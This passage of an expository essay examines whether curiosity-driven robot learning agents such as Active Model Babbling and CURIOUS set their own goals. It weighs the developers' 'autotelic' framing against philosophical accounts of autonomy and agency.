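| | Blocks | Cart | About 8% |
| Physical robot | Its hand | Left joystick | 0.2% |
| | Left joystick | Right joystick | 3.3% |
| | Right joystick | Toy robot | 23% |

Even if only 0.1% of its attempts with the stick move the toy, the agent will eventually move it if it practises for long enough. After the first success, the agent has a movement it can vary, and its progress with the toy can start to rise.

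Random movements are much less productive in the Minecraft setting. They reached the pickaxe in 0.04% of episodes, broke a block in 0.00025%, and never moved the cart in more than 800,000 episodes. On the physical robot, however, random arm movements touched the left joystick in 2.9% of attempts, far more often than practice with the hand did, so touching the joystick doesn't depend on practising with the hand first.

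The agents chose their own objects, so these percentages don't isolate the effect of practising with one object rather than another. An agent usually practises with the stick later in a run than with its hand, and by then it has more movements to draw on. But the order makes physical sense, since the arm can't move the toy without the stick.

The agents' progress estimates rose in the order of the chains. In one run from 2016, progress rose first for the hand, then for the magnetic stick at around attempt 10,000, and then for a magnetic toy at around attempt 20,000. Two Minecraft agents running the same program first moved the cart after about 14,000 and 26,000 episodes, so chance discoveries considerably affected the timing.

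Forestier and Oudeyer point out that the sticks have no special status for the agent. The program represents a stick in the same way as a black square, and it doesn't store the fact that the stick can move a toy. The agent practises with the stick because it is getting better at moving it, not in order to move the toy later. For the same reason, it also practises with the useless shovel. Forestier and Oudeyer suggest that a later system could represent and use dependencies like the one between the stick and the toy.

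An agent can also reach the end of a chain without mastering it. In 100 runs with the simulated arm, agents moved the magnetic toy to a median of 3% of its possible final positions, and to about 0% in at least a quarter of the runs. A few agents reached around 60%. Forestier and colleagues asked agents trained in Minecraft to move the cart to 1,000 different places, and the median agent succeeded in 11% of cases. With the pickaxe, it reached 45% of targets, and many of the targets it missed were impossible.

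### What changes with experience

The modular agent updates its memory, its way of choosing movements and its preferences among objects, but not its goal spaces, because its pseudocode omits the general architecture's step for updating them. The pseudocode also includes a step for updating how the agent chooses targets for an object, but in the experiments the agent always chose targets at random, so that step had nothing to change.

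An agent can therefore almost stop practising with the cat, but it can't remove the cat from its list of objects. It also can't combine two spaces. With the simulated arm, it can aim to move the magnetic stick or the magnetic toy to a particular place, but not to put the two side by side. If the two ended up side by side by accident, the agent would store that outcome, but no target in any of its 15 spaces describes it.

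### CURIOUS

*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) applied this way of choosing to deep reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains a neural network by trial and error. The earlier agents relied on stored movements, which they could copy and vary but which didn't generalise well to new starting situations. CURIOUS uses one network for all its targets. At each step, the network receives the current state of the scene, the target and a code for the kind of task, and outputs the next action.

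Colas and colleagues tested it on a simulated robotic arm at a table with two cubes in random positions. They defined four *modules*, each consisting of a goal space and a reward function:

- reach a point with the gripper
- push the first cube to a point on the table
- pick up the first cube and place it at a point in space
- stack the first cube on the second

Three of the four modules concern where the first cube ends up, so modules no longer match objects one to one. Some experiments also included modules for pushing cubes that were out of reach and moved at random.

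The agent again chooses a module by learning progress and then a random target within it. It spends 10% of its episodes testing itself on random modules without exploratory noise. Its competence on a module is its success rate over the last 300 tests of that module, and learning progress is the difference between that rate and the rate over the previous 300. In the other episodes, it picks a module at random 40% of the time and in proportion to the absolute value of learning progress 60% of the time. With four modules, each therefore has at least a 10% chance of being picked in these episodes.

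Using the absolute value of progress means the agent again favours declining skills, as in SAGG-RIAC. This is useful for a neural network because training on one task can damage its performance on another. In one run, the agent got worse at picking up and placing the cube after about 80,000 episodes. Its measured progress for that module became large and negative, so it practised the module more. In another experiment, Colas and colleagues shifted the agent's perception of the second cube partway through training. The agent regained 95% of its earlier performance in about 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for a version that chose modules at random.

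CURIOUS also uses learning progress to decide what to learn from its memory. For example, if the arm bumped into the first cube while trying to reach a point, the agent can replay that episode as if it had been trying to push the cube. If the agent has a 60% chance of choosing to practise pushing, it also uses about 60% of the replayed experience to train on pushing.

In the five runs that Colas and colleagues show, the agent always learned to reach first and to push second. The order of the two harder skills varied, and in some runs the agent learned both at the same time. The designers had fixed the four modules but not this order. An early success at stacking, for example, could raise the agent's measured progress in stacking, which led to more practice and more successes.

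They also made choosing targets easier than in the earlier experiments, because every target in the four main modules was reachable. They describe the hand-made modules and goal spaces as scaffolding for the study, and suggest that later agents could learn them from experience or use SAGG-RIAC to choose targets within a module. *MAGELLAN* (2025) applies learning progress to agents built on large language models. Its agent learned to group goals by itself and did about as well as one that estimated progress using expert-defined groups.

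## The view that these agents set their own goals

An Active Model Babbling agent picks which joystick to move and the path it should follow, without instruction from the engineer who starts the program, and its developers describe this as the agent setting its own goals. In the 2017 preprint, Forestier and colleagues describe children's learning as self-generation, self-selection, self-ordering and self-experimentation of goals, and they wanted machines to have similar properties. In the 2022 article, they keep the four terms and sum them up as "autotelic" learning, from the Greek words for "self" and "end".

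For the robot with the joysticks, self-generation means producing a target together with the function that scores it. Self-selection means using learning progress to choose what to practise, self-ordering is the resulting sequence, and self-experimentation is the physical practice. Generation and selection partly overlap because the robot compares objects with one another but does not compare the possible targets for an object.

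### The argument in four steps

The developers don't present a formal argument, but their papers contain the material for one:

1. Nobody gives the agent a particular target to reach.
2. The agent constructs the function that scores attempts at each target.
3. The agent decides what to practise from its own record of attempts.
4. No outside reward tells the agent which targets matter.

If all four are true, no engineer could have set the target the agent is pursuing at a given moment, so the target must be the agent's own.

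Step 1 comes from a comparison with infants. Forestier and colleagues point out that no engineer imposes a single target on an infant, writes a curriculum for it or gives it a database of training examples. The same is true of their robots. But they also say that children choose among problems they imagine, in a space that may be open-ended, whereas the robots' targets all belonged to a fixed list of objects. The comparison therefore works for individual targets, but less well for the range of possible targets.

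Step 2 relies on the 2017 framework's definition of a goal, under which sampling a goal is equivalent to sampling a reward function. In reinforcement learning, the reward function defines the task, so whoever picks it decides what counts as success. For example, whether a knock to the left is a failure depends on the target the wheeled robot picked.

The agent uses learning progress in step 3. Its past results determine which objects it favours, and since runs of the same program produce different results, the agent turns to each object at different times in different runs.

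Step 4 needs a qualification, because the 2017 framework does contain an outside standard. Forestier and colleagues define the loss of a policy Π, which is a measure of how badly it does, as

L(Π) = −E[R(p, c, θ, o)]

Here p is a problem and c a starting situation, both drawn from a test distribution that the experimenters choose. θ is the movement that Π picks, o is the outcome, R is the reward for that outcome on problem p, and E is the average. The agent doesn't know the test distribution, so it can't compute this loss or practise for the test. If the experimenters only care about moving the ball one metre to the right, the agent will still spend time pushing it left and backwards. Forestier and colleagues call the learning problem "unsupervised" for this reason. Step 4 is therefore true of the agent's practice, even though the experimenters may know which skills they want.

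### The contrast with ordinary goal-conditioned learning

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) describes the typical case in reinforcement learning, in which a task designer specifies both the rewards and the way the agent represents its situation. The designer of a chess program, for example, might set the reward to 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

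Goal-conditioned learning trains one policy for many goals, as CURIOUS does, but this alone doesn't make the goals the agent's own. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020; journal version 2022), explains that in the standard version the experimenter sets the goals and provides the reward function for each. It calls such agents "externally motivated". *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) likewise distinguishes "extrinsic goals" from goals that the agent chooses.

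The difference can be small. Two robotic arms might learn to push a cube to a point on a table, using the same neural network and distance formula. One gets each point from the experimenter's script, and the other samples it itself. Colas and colleagues would call only the second arm autotelic. They note that researchers can often convert an externally motivated agent into an autotelic one by moving the goal generator inside the agent.

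The 2022 article by Forestier and colleagues offers an even closer comparison, because it calls two of its control conditions "extrinsically motivated". In one, the agent practises only with an object that interests the engineer, such as the magnetic toy. In the other, the simulated arm practises with its hand, the magnetic stick, the magnetic toy, the Velcro stick and the Velcro toy in that order, for 20,000 attempts each. Both kinds of agent still pick their own targets for the object and score their own attempts, so step 2 is as true of them as of Active Model Babbling, but they do not choose the object. The developers' labels therefore depend less on who constructs the scoring function than on who decides what to practise.

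### What "autotelic" means

Colas and colleagues define autotelic agents as agents "intrinsically motivated to represent, generate, pursue and master their own goals". A goal is a pair (z, R), where z is a compact description of the goal, such as the coordinates of a target, and R is its fitness function. They adapt this from Elliot and Fryer's definition in psychology, in which a goal is a mental representation of a future object that an organism is committed to approach or avoid. To extend that definition to learning programs, Colas and colleagues treat the program as the organism and the maximisation of future reward as the approach. They take commitment to mean that the representation directly influences behaviour. A sampled target influences behaviour in this way for the length of an attempt, so by this standard it is a short-lived goal.

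They then list four things that an agent has to learn if it starts without any goals. The right-hand column applies their list to Active Model Babbling:

| What the agent has to learn | In Active Model Babbling |
|---|---|
| A compact description of each goal | The designer chose it, for example the coordinates of a stick |
| Which descriptions count as valid goals | The designer set the bounds |
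| How often to sample each goal | The agent adjusts this between objects, but not within one |
| The function that measures progress | The designer wrote a distance formula, and the agent supplies the target |

According to *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, only a few architectures handle all four. Colas and colleagues still call any architecture "autotelic" if the agent selects its own goals, which is the third item. Agents whose designers supplied everything else are "simple" autotelic agents, and those that also learn their own reward functions can count as "complete" ones. Colas and colleagues present the whole IMGEP family as autotelic, but add that sampling goals from a predefined, bounded space falls short of the full problem they pose.

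The survey contains a demanding definition and a lenient one. SAGG-RIAC and Active Model Babbling clearly meet the lenient one. They meet the demanding one only if an agent can "represent" goals without having learned the representation. Elsewhere, Colas and colleagues say that autotelic agents should *learn* to represent their goals, which these two don't do.

The survey's own example, Agent57, shows another difficulty with the lenient definition. Agent57 is a reinforcement learning agent that picks, at the start of each training episode, how to weigh outside rewards against rewards for exploring. Its developers don't describe this as choosing a goal. Colas and colleagues argue that the weighting can be treated as a goal, and that Agent57 becomes autotelic, with no change to the program, if the mechanism that picks the weighting is counted as part of the agent. If the label depends on where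 an observer draws the agent's boundary, we learn little about the agent from it. Defenders of the view can reply that some boundaries are better justified than others. In Active Model Babbling, the rule for choosing objects depends on the agent's own memory and affects what enters that memory next, so it would be artificial to leave the rule outside the agent.

Another passage fits the simple agents badly. Colas and colleagues write that autotelic agents are hard to evaluate because experimenters may be unable to survey everything the agents might do, and they call this perhaps the agents' most interesting feature. But Forestier and colleagues already knew the dimensions and bounds of every goal space, so they could measure what share of the possible final positions an object had reached.

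The abstract of an earlier version of the survey, *Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, calls for agents that "generate, select and learn to solve their own problems". The later abstract adds "represent" to the list and introduces the word "autotelic". Other researchers have since used both lists. Teodorescu and Yuan describe autotelic agents as able to choose which goal to pursue in an environment without rewards. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues, 2023) calls for an agent that generates goals and learns to achieve them from its own motivation, without external supervision. A 2025 overview, *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning*, includes representing goals again, saying that agents must "autonomously represent, generate, and master their own goals". Readers of a recent paper therefore can't tell from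 the word "autotelic" alone whether the agent learned its goal space or received it from an engineer.

### Who builds the goals

Forestier and colleagues also changed their wording. In 2017, they assumed that the machine could sample goals from a space of problems, and stated that the engineer provided the representation of that space. In 2022, they assumed that the agent could construct a goal space, and wrote that it "autonomously builds its goals". The robot's goal spaces had hardly changed, and engineers still designed them by hand, which the developers consider a limitation. The new wording fits the 2022 article's broader definition of a goal and doesn't reflect the robot taking over more of the engineer's work.

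A footnote in the same article says that the mathematical operators for constructing goals are predefined "in existing work and in this paper". This looks as if it contradicts the claim that the agent builds its goals. Whether it does depends on what building involves. In the simulated setting with final positions, every scoring function has the same form:

score = −(distance between the final position of [object] and [point])

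The agent fills in the two blanks. If it enters "magnetic stick" and (0.4, 0.9), it has a function that no engineer wrote and that may not have existed in any earlier run. In this sense, the agent builds the goal using operators the engineer provides. Similarly, someone who fills in an order form decides what to order, even though the shop designed the form.

The two statements conflict if building a goal includes deciding what kind of thing can be a goal, because the form of the goals is fixed in advance. The footnote suggests that the developers mean "building a goal" in a more modest sense that doesn't include this decision.

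Forestier and colleagues' claim about goal *spaces* is harder to defend. They write that the agent can "autonomously generate" a goal space from the measurements of each object. But in the version they ran, the program fixes these spaces before the first attempt, and every agent running it in the same setting gets the same ones. Chance and the agent's record affect which target it chooses but not how the spaces are constructed, so "autonomously" here means only that a program constructs them.

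### Goals that come from motivations

An older account supports the developers without relying on the idea of building. *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) divides things into objects, agents and autonomous agents. An agent is an object that serves a goal, which can be someone else's. A cup, for example, is an agent while it serves someone's goal of storing coffee. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end, so some agents, the autonomous ones, must generate their own.

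On this account, autonomous agents generate goals from *motivations*. A goal is a state of affairs to achieve in the environment. A motivation is a desire or preference that can lead an agent to generate and adopt goals, and that also affects how it pursues them. Greed, for instance, doesn't describe a state of the world, but it can lead someone to adopt the goal of robbing a bank.

Luck and d'Inverno illustrate this with a robot that fits tyres on a production line. It has three motivations: achievement (defined in terms of fitting tyres), hunger (concerning its power level) and self-preservation. When its power runs low, it can drop the goal of fitting tyres and generate the goal of recharging. If it is about to overheat, it can generate the goal of pausing. They call the robot autonomous because it generates these goals in response to its environment and nobody imposes them. An engineer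 would have had to give the robot its three motivations, but Luck and d'Inverno don't treat this as an objection.

They don't discuss learning progress, so it takes an extension of their account to ask whether it would count as a motivation. It meets some of their requirements better than others:

- **It is not a state of affairs.** Learning progress compares attempts in the agent's memory, and no position of the stick would amount to having achieved it. It relates to the target (0.4, 0.9) roughly as greed relates to robbing the bank.
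- **It leads to goals, but incompletely.** In Active Model Babbling, learning progress gives the agent a reason to practise with the stick, but not to aim for (0.4, 0.9) instead of some other point. The connection is closer in SAGG-RIAC, where it also favours some regions of the target space over others.
- **It has little effect on how the agent pursues a goal.** In Luck and d'Inverno's formal model, an autonomous agent's choice of action depends on its motivations as well as its goals. Once an Active Model Babbling agent has a target, learning progress plays no part in the search for a movement. CURIOUS comes closer to the model because learning progress also influences which stored experience its network trains on.
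- **It is debatable whether it is "non-derivative".** Luck and d'Inverno use this word for motivations that don't derive from anything further, and the program has no higher aim from which it derives learning progress. But its designers do. As Colas and colleagues explain, designers want long-term improvement across the goal space, usually can't optimise it directly, and use measures such as learning progress as a substitute.

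If the last point ruled out learning progress, it would also rule out the tyre robot's hunger, which presumably exists to keep the production line running. Similarly, Colas and colleagues note that the processes by which people discover skills emerged from evolution, which maximised reproductive success, but don't aim at any specific future task. It is therefore reasonable to count learning progress as a motivation in Luck and d'Inverno's sense, and Active Model Babbling agents as autonomous.

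On Luck and d'Inverno's account, however, a Random Model Babbling agent isn't autonomous. Nobody gives it its targets, but it has nothing resembling a preference among objects. It does qualify as autotelic under the survey's lenient definition, since Colas and colleagues accept uninformed sampling as a way for an agent to generate goals. Colas and colleagues also allow for degrees, calling agents more advanced the more of the four learning problems they tackle, whereas Luck and d'Inverno treat autonomy as either present or absent.

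Luck and d'Inverno don't specify exactly how a motivation produces a goal, which they describe as a difficult issue. Their definition could therefore cover both a robot that responds to low power by picking "recharge" from a list of three goals an engineer wrote and a robot that works out for itself that a wall socket would help.

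## The view that they only select among goals set by the designer

A robot that picks "recharge" from a list of three goals makes a choice, but an engineer decided what it could choose from. Those who disagree with the developers think the same is true of goal exploration robots, which therefore select goals without setting any. A space such as "all positions of the ball" contains infinitely many possible goals, but an engineer still decided to include ball positions and leave out sounds.

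Part of this criticism comes from the developers. *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration*, by Alexandre Péré, Olivier Sigaud, Forestier and Oudeyer, objects that earlier agents sampled their goals in a "specifically engineered feature space, limiting their autonomy". The 2022 article also admits this limitation. *Intrisically Motivated Goal Space Creation for Autonomous Goal-Directed Exploration* criticizes Baranes and Oudeyer's method on similar grounds, noting that the robot had one type of action, that its sensory spaces had only two or three dimensions, and that its goal space "was predefined by hand".

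The researchers behind both papers think a hand-made space makes an agent less autonomous, but they still regard the goals as the agent's own. Péré and colleagues call the goals "self-generated" in the same sentence that criticises the engineered space, and the other paper calls them "self-assigned". Both groups also have a practical worry that an engineer may not understand what the robot will learn about, or know which outcomes it can produce. The claim that the agents set no goals at all is stronger than these criticisms and needs other arguments.

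### Replacing the hand-made space

One way to answer the objection that an engineer designed the space is to let the agent learn it. Péré and colleagues did this in two stages. In the first, the learner only observed. A program placed a ball at random positions in a square and turned each scene into an image of 70 by 70 pixels, and an algorithm learned to compress each image into a few numbers. In the second, the learner practised moving the ball with a simulated seven-jointed arm. It sampled targets from the compressed space, favouring those that resembled many of the images from the first stage, and scored each attempt by the distance between the target's numbers and those for the final image.

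The researchers didn't give this agent the ball's coordinates, but in one set of runs they gave the compressed space two dimensions, the number needed to describe a position in a square. In another set they gave it ten, and the agent explored just as well. With several of the compression algorithms they tried, it discovered about as wide a range of ball positions as an agent using coordinates supplied by an engineer.

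But the researchers still shaped the space through the images. The arm didn't appear in them, and only the ball's position changed from one image to the next. An algorithm that compresses such images well has little to represent besides the coordinates an engineer would have written down. Péré and colleagues also froze the space after the first stage, fixed the distance measure and used the same rule for drawing targets throughout.

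Cartoni and Baldassarre (2018), in *Autonomous discovery of the goal space to learn a parameterized skill*, point out that some outside process has to show this agent the possible outcomes, so the method still relies on knowledge of them. Péré and colleagues compare the first stage to an infant's first weeks, when it watches other people move things long before it can do so itself. The comparison would be more convincing if the images had come from an ordinary room, but the experimenters generated them, and they covered every position to which the arm could move the ball, plus some it couldn't reach.

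Cartoni and Baldassarre's own algorithm does not use these images. The agent stores a camera image of the result of each attempt. It then finds the result that differs most, on average, from its nearest neighbours, and repeats the movement that produced it with some random noise. If the ball has ended up 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0 metres away, the agent will vary the movement that sent it 3.0 metres, because that area probably contains more undiscovered results. In simulations, agents using this method learned to position an arm, push an object and change an object's colour, often about as well from images as from variables the researchers had chosen.

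However, this agent samples only targets it has already reached. It avoids the predefined space by skipping the step that the developers of goal exploration call generating a goal.

### Targets as means to a fixed aim

Cartoni and Baldassarre state exactly what the practice is for. The agent has to learn which movement produces each outcome "so that we can later ask the agent to achieve any goal". They test it on N outcomes, drawn at random from those it is able to produce:

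performance = (number of outcomes it reproduces closely enough) / N

The designers of the earlier agents also wanted competence across a whole space. A critic can use this to argue that the agents set no goals:

1. The agent pursues each target only because this improves its competence across the space.
2. Something pursued only for the sake of something else is a means and not an end.
3. The only end is competence across the space, and the designer chose that.

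The way the agents treat their targets supports step 1. The robot with the joysticks makes one attempt lasting a few seconds, then moves on whether or not it hit the target. A miss that sends the ball somewhere new can add more to its memory than a hit. If the robot valued the target for its own sake, we would expect it to try again after a miss.

But step 1 can mean either that the targets are means for the designers or that they are means for the agent. The designers wanted competence across the space, and the targets are means to that in their plan, but this doesn't make them means for the agent. An Active Model Babbling agent has nothing in its program that represents this aim or works out which target would best serve it. It selects the object by learning progress and the target at random, while a Random Model Babbling agent selects both at random. Similarly, a music teacher might tell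 a pupil to play whatever she likes for an hour because it will improve her sight-reading. Each piece is a means for the teacher, but the pupil may choose a waltz simply because she wants to play it.

If the argument worked, it would also rule out many goals that people set themselves. Someone who is bored might decide to learn Portuguese. She didn't choose to be bored, or to be the kind of person who likes getting better at things, but she did set herself that goal. People also set themselves goals that are clearly means to an end, such as getting up at six to catch a train. So even if every target is a means, it doesn't follow that the agent set no goals.

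The same problem arises for much simpler creatures. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal", meaning that an organism has to keep doing things to go on existing. They count a bacterium swimming towards food as a genuine agent, although everything it does serves this one aim. If a fixed aim disqualifies the robot, it should disqualify the bacterium too. A critic who wants to treat them differently has to point to some other difference, such as where the aim comes from.

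The comparison with people has a limit. The person learning Portuguese may come to love the language and carry on long after she has stopped being bored. None of the robots could become attached to a target in this way, because a target guides a single attempt and is then kept only as a record in memory. The argument is therefore right that the robots don't hold their targets as lasting ends, but it doesn't show that somebody else set the targets.

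Letting the agent learn its goal space wouldn't answer this argument. The arm in Péré and colleagues' experiment learns its goal space, but it practises for the same reason as the earlier robots. Cartoni and Baldassarre's agent has no predefined goal space, but its objective is just as fixed.

### A rule that the agent cannot question

An Active Model Babbling agent can switch from practising with its hand to practising with the stick, but it can't decide that learning progress is a poor reason for choosing what to practise. The engineer fixes the formula for learning progress, the share of random choices and the weight of each new measurement. A critic might conclude that the agent's choices belong to the engineer.

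In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a well-known account of what it takes to stand back from one's own motives. He distinguished first-order desires, such as a desire for a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about desires. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a page on a university philosophy site, explains the idea with his example of a psychologist who treats addicts. She might want to feel a desire for the drug to understand her patients, without wanting to act on it. If she also wanted the desire to determine what she did, she would have what Frankfurt called a *second-order volition*. He called a creature without any second-order volitions a *wanton*, which acts on whichever desire is strongest and doesn't care which one that is.

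Frankfurt wasn't writing about robots, so testing them by his account requires extending it. A target would play roughly the role of a first-order desire, since it moves the robot to act. Learning progress influences which targets the robot gets, but that doesn't make it a second-order desire, because it is used only to compare things to practise, not to assess whether it is a good basis for choosing among them. To have something like a second-order volition, the robot would need a preference about its own goal policy, for instance to be guided by novelty instead, and this preference would have to be able to change the policy. None of the agents from SAGG-RIAC to CURIOUS has such a preference, so by this test they are all wantons at best.

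Engineers could add a layer that compares several goal policies and keeps the most productive one. But this layer would need its own rule for comparing them, and the critic could ask who wrote that rule. People have a similar problem, since nobody chooses the first standards by which they judge their desires.

The main difficulty with using Frankfurt's test here is that he designed it to explain what makes someone a person and what it means to have free will, not what it takes to set a goal. Wantons fail the test, but they still want things, and he allows that they can reason about how to get them. He thought that only humans appear to form second-order desires, and Frankfurt (2005) still considered it very likely that no other animal tries to work out what it is really like or what it is up to. Yet a cat stalking a mouse has a goal that nobody gave it. The test therefore sets a standard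 for self-government, which is more demanding than setting a goal.

An essay on Frankfurt by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon helps to explain why the two are easy to confuse. Scanlon describes a dispute between Frankfurt and Terence Penelhum, who emphasised that everything in a person's mental life belongs to that person. Frankfurt thought this was true only in a crude, literal sense and looked for a stricter one, which Scanlon says has proved elusive. The target belongs to the robot in the literal sense, because it is in the robot's memory and guides its arm, but not in the strict sense if that requires the robot to endorse what moves it. A critic who requires endorsement from the robot, however, should require it from the cat as well.

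The argument also combines two demands, that the agent can question its rule and that it can drop the rule. An agent can meet one without meeting the other. An addict who is glad to be addicted, for example, endorses a craving that he couldn't get rid of. Frankfurt's account is about endorsement, and in 2005 he described reason and love as placing "rigorous constraints" on people, so he probably would not require people to be able to drop everything that moves them.

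*Defining Agency* gives the critic better support. In a footnote, Barandiaran and colleagues argue that a subsystem, even one inside the agent's body, acts as an external constraint if it regulates the agent by a fixed norm that doesn't depend on the agent's current state and organisation. The rule for choosing objects seems to fit this description because, although its selections depend on the agent's record, the norm that more progress is better never changes.

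Barandiaran and colleagues say, however, that this requirement remains difficult to spell out. They leave open what to make of a reflex, which can help an organism even though it works independently of the rest of the body. If every fixed rule inside a creature counted as external, many things animals do would no longer be their own actions.

A learned goal space wouldn't answer this argument either, because the agent would still need a rule for drawing targets from it. The arm in Péré and colleagues' experiment learned its space but drew targets from the same distribution throughout, so it had less control over its targets than an Active Model Babbling agent, which adjusts its preferences as it learns. The critic is asking for an agent that can evaluate and change its goal policy, and an agent could do that in a hand-made space.

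### Nothing at stake for the robot

If the robot with the joysticks never learned to move the ball, it would carry on exactly as before. Some philosophers and artificial life researchers think this is why a robot's goals aren't its own. In *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy* (2005), Pim Haselager notes that roboticists use "autonomy" for machines that perform tasks independently, while philosophers tend to mean the capacity to choose goals for oneself. He also asks what makes a goal genuinely one's own, and answers that it is the body and its continuing effort to keep itself stable.

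This account separates owning a goal from choosing it. An animal doesn't choose to need food, but finding food is its own goal because its body depends on it. A robot might choose all its targets and own none of them. The robot with the joysticks can aim for any of a huge number of ball paths, but its body is in the same condition wherever the ball ends up.

Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, make a related distinction:

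- **Behavioural autonomy** concerns what a system does, such as how stably and flexibly it interacts with its surroundings. A designer can decide what counts as the system.
- **Constitutive autonomy** concerns how a system exists. It has to produce and maintain itself as a distinct unit, as a cell does when its chemical reactions build the membrane that holds them together.

Some roboticists expect autonomous systems to devise their own goals. Froese and colleagues, who distinguish behavioural from constitutive autonomy, place such claims on the behavioural side and think that talk of goals there is generally a loose metaphor. As an example, they quote a writer who attributes to both humans and thermostats a "single, overriding concern" with what to do next. Under this distinction, goal-exploring robots would have considerable behavioural autonomy, since they can practise thousands of times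 without instruction, but no constitutive autonomy, because the practice does not produce or maintain the robot.

Barandiaran and colleagues turn the idea into three conditions for being an agent. The system must define itself as an individual, be an active source of its interaction with the environment, and regulate this interaction by a norm it generates. The first three rows of the table come from their paper, and the last applies their conditions to goal exploration.

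| Case | Defines itself as an individual | Active source of the interaction | Follows a norm it generates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kitten being warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robot practising with a joystick | No | Partly, since it moves its own arm | No, unless a sampled target counts |

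The developers might dispute this view. When the robot samples a target, it creates a standard that the next attempt can meet or miss, and no engineer chose that particular standard. *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (2013) distinguishes establishing norms from following them. In a weak sense, the robot does both, because it establishes a norm when it samples a target and follows that norm when it searches for a movement to reach the target.

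Barandiaran and colleagues take a stronger view, that norms come from the conditions a system needs to keep going. The agent therefore has to benefit or suffer from what it does in a way that affects its continued activity. They specifically exclude systems that only optimise "an externally fixed function". An engineer fixed both the distance formula and the measure of learning progress, so filling in a new target probably wouldn't meet their standard.

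SAGG-RIAC and CURIOUS respond to falling competence with more practice, which resembles an organism correcting a harmful change. In one experiment, CURIOUS recovered most of a lost skill this way. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that an agent might maintain habits or patterns of behaviour instead of a living body, but neither program has a target level of competence to maintain. Both respond only to changes in competence, so a skill that has dropped to zero and stayed there gets no more practice than one that has stayed perfect. An animal, by contrast, has to keep looking for food while it is hungry, even if its hunger has levelled off.

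If having a goal requires having something to lose, there is a strong case that robots exploring predefined goal spaces don't have goals. However, that case has little to do with the spaces being predefined. Froese (2007), in *On the Role of AI in the Ongoing Paradigm Shift*, writes that the AI systems of the time didn't constitute their own identity, and that observers projected onto them whatever identity they seemed to have. This would apply equally to a robot that had learned its goal space from years of camera images, which would have different things to aim for but still nothing to lose by missing them.

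A robot with a predefined space might even do better by Haselager's standard than one with a learned space. If a robot had to push a lever to recharge its battery, and its engineer gave it a space of lever positions, its targets would have some connection to keeping its body running. The targets of a robot with a learned space and a permanent power cable would have no such connection. Neither robot would produce and maintain itself as a cell does, so neither would have constitutive autonomy.

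A critic can accept that the argument covers all these robots and still think it is correct, but the argument then supports a different conclusion from the critic's original one. If a robot with nothing at stake has no goals, it isn't selecting among anyone's goals when it samples the point (0.4, 0.9) for the stick. The designer may have no interest in that point and may never learn that the robot picked it. Calling the point the designer's goal would be wrong unless writing a rule that covers every target counts as setting each one.

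## The view that autonomy is relative to a particular decision

The developers and their critics mostly agree about what happens in a run, but disagree about which facts show whether the agent sets its own goals. An engineer chose to track the stick's position, and no engineer chose the point (0.4, 0.9). On a third view, neither fact settles this, because the question is incomplete until the person asking specifies which decision they mean and from whom the agent is supposed to be independent.

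### Autonomous from whom, and about what

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, argued that autonomy is a relation. He treated autonomy from the environment separately from autonomy from other agents. He also distinguished *executive* autonomy, which is about how to achieve a goal, from *motivational* autonomy, which is about which goals to have. A taxi driver who picks the route to a destination her passenger chose has executive autonomy from the passenger, but not motivational autonomy.

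In the slides of a later lecture, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, Castelfranchi (2011) describes autonomy as a relation in which X is autonomous from Y, in context C, as regards a particular goal or action. The driver may be autonomous from her passenger about the route until the passenger insists on the motorway, but still not be autonomous from the traffic police.

Castelfranchi's account is about agents in general, so applying it to Active Model Babbling extends it. Whether the system counts as autonomous then depends on each term of the relation. For example, the robot with the joysticks is autonomous from the environment in choosing a target when it ignores the current scene, but less autonomous from it in choosing a movement.

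The robot's autonomy also depends on the context. During practice, nobody tells the robot what to aim for, but in a test the experimenters give it a target to reach. Castelfranchi distinguishes goals that someone writes into an agent from goals that the agent adopts from someone else for a motive of its own and could refuse. The test targets are of the written-in kind, because the program has no step at which it could refuse one.

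Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, add that an agent can be autonomous or dependent with respect to a resource it needs. They also note that belonging to a group can limit an agent's autonomy in some ways and increase it in others, because the group provides resources. Similarly, the robot depends on its designers for the system that tracks 15 objects, and without that system it couldn't aim for a position of the ball.

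Many current discussions of autonomy specify only one Y. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a system is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Its five levels run from the user as operator to the user as observer. A practising Active Model Babbling agent would presumably be at the top level, because people only watch it. The same goes for a Random Model Babbling agent and for the control agent that practises with five objects in an order the engineer fixed, so the scale can't distinguish between the three. It was built to help developers decide how closely people should supervise a system, and for that purpose it doesn't matter who chose the goal spaces.

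### Autonomy by degrees

The philosopher Margaret Boden (1993), in *Autonomy and Artificiality*, reached a related conclusion from a different starting point. She wanted to reconcile two intuitions. One is that a creature is less autonomous if its surroundings determine what it does. The other, common among researchers who built insect-like robots, is that a creature following a plan that someone put into it is a mere puppet. Boden's solution was that autonomy comes in degrees, along three dimensions:

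1. how far the creature's own past, rather than just the present state of the world, shapes its responses
2. how far the mechanisms that control it are self-generated instead of imposed from outside
3. how far it can reflect on those mechanisms or selectively modify them

Boden wasn't writing about goal exploration either, but her dimensions are easy to apply to it. Active Model Babbling ranks high on the first, because two agents with the same program and different records will practise with different objects.

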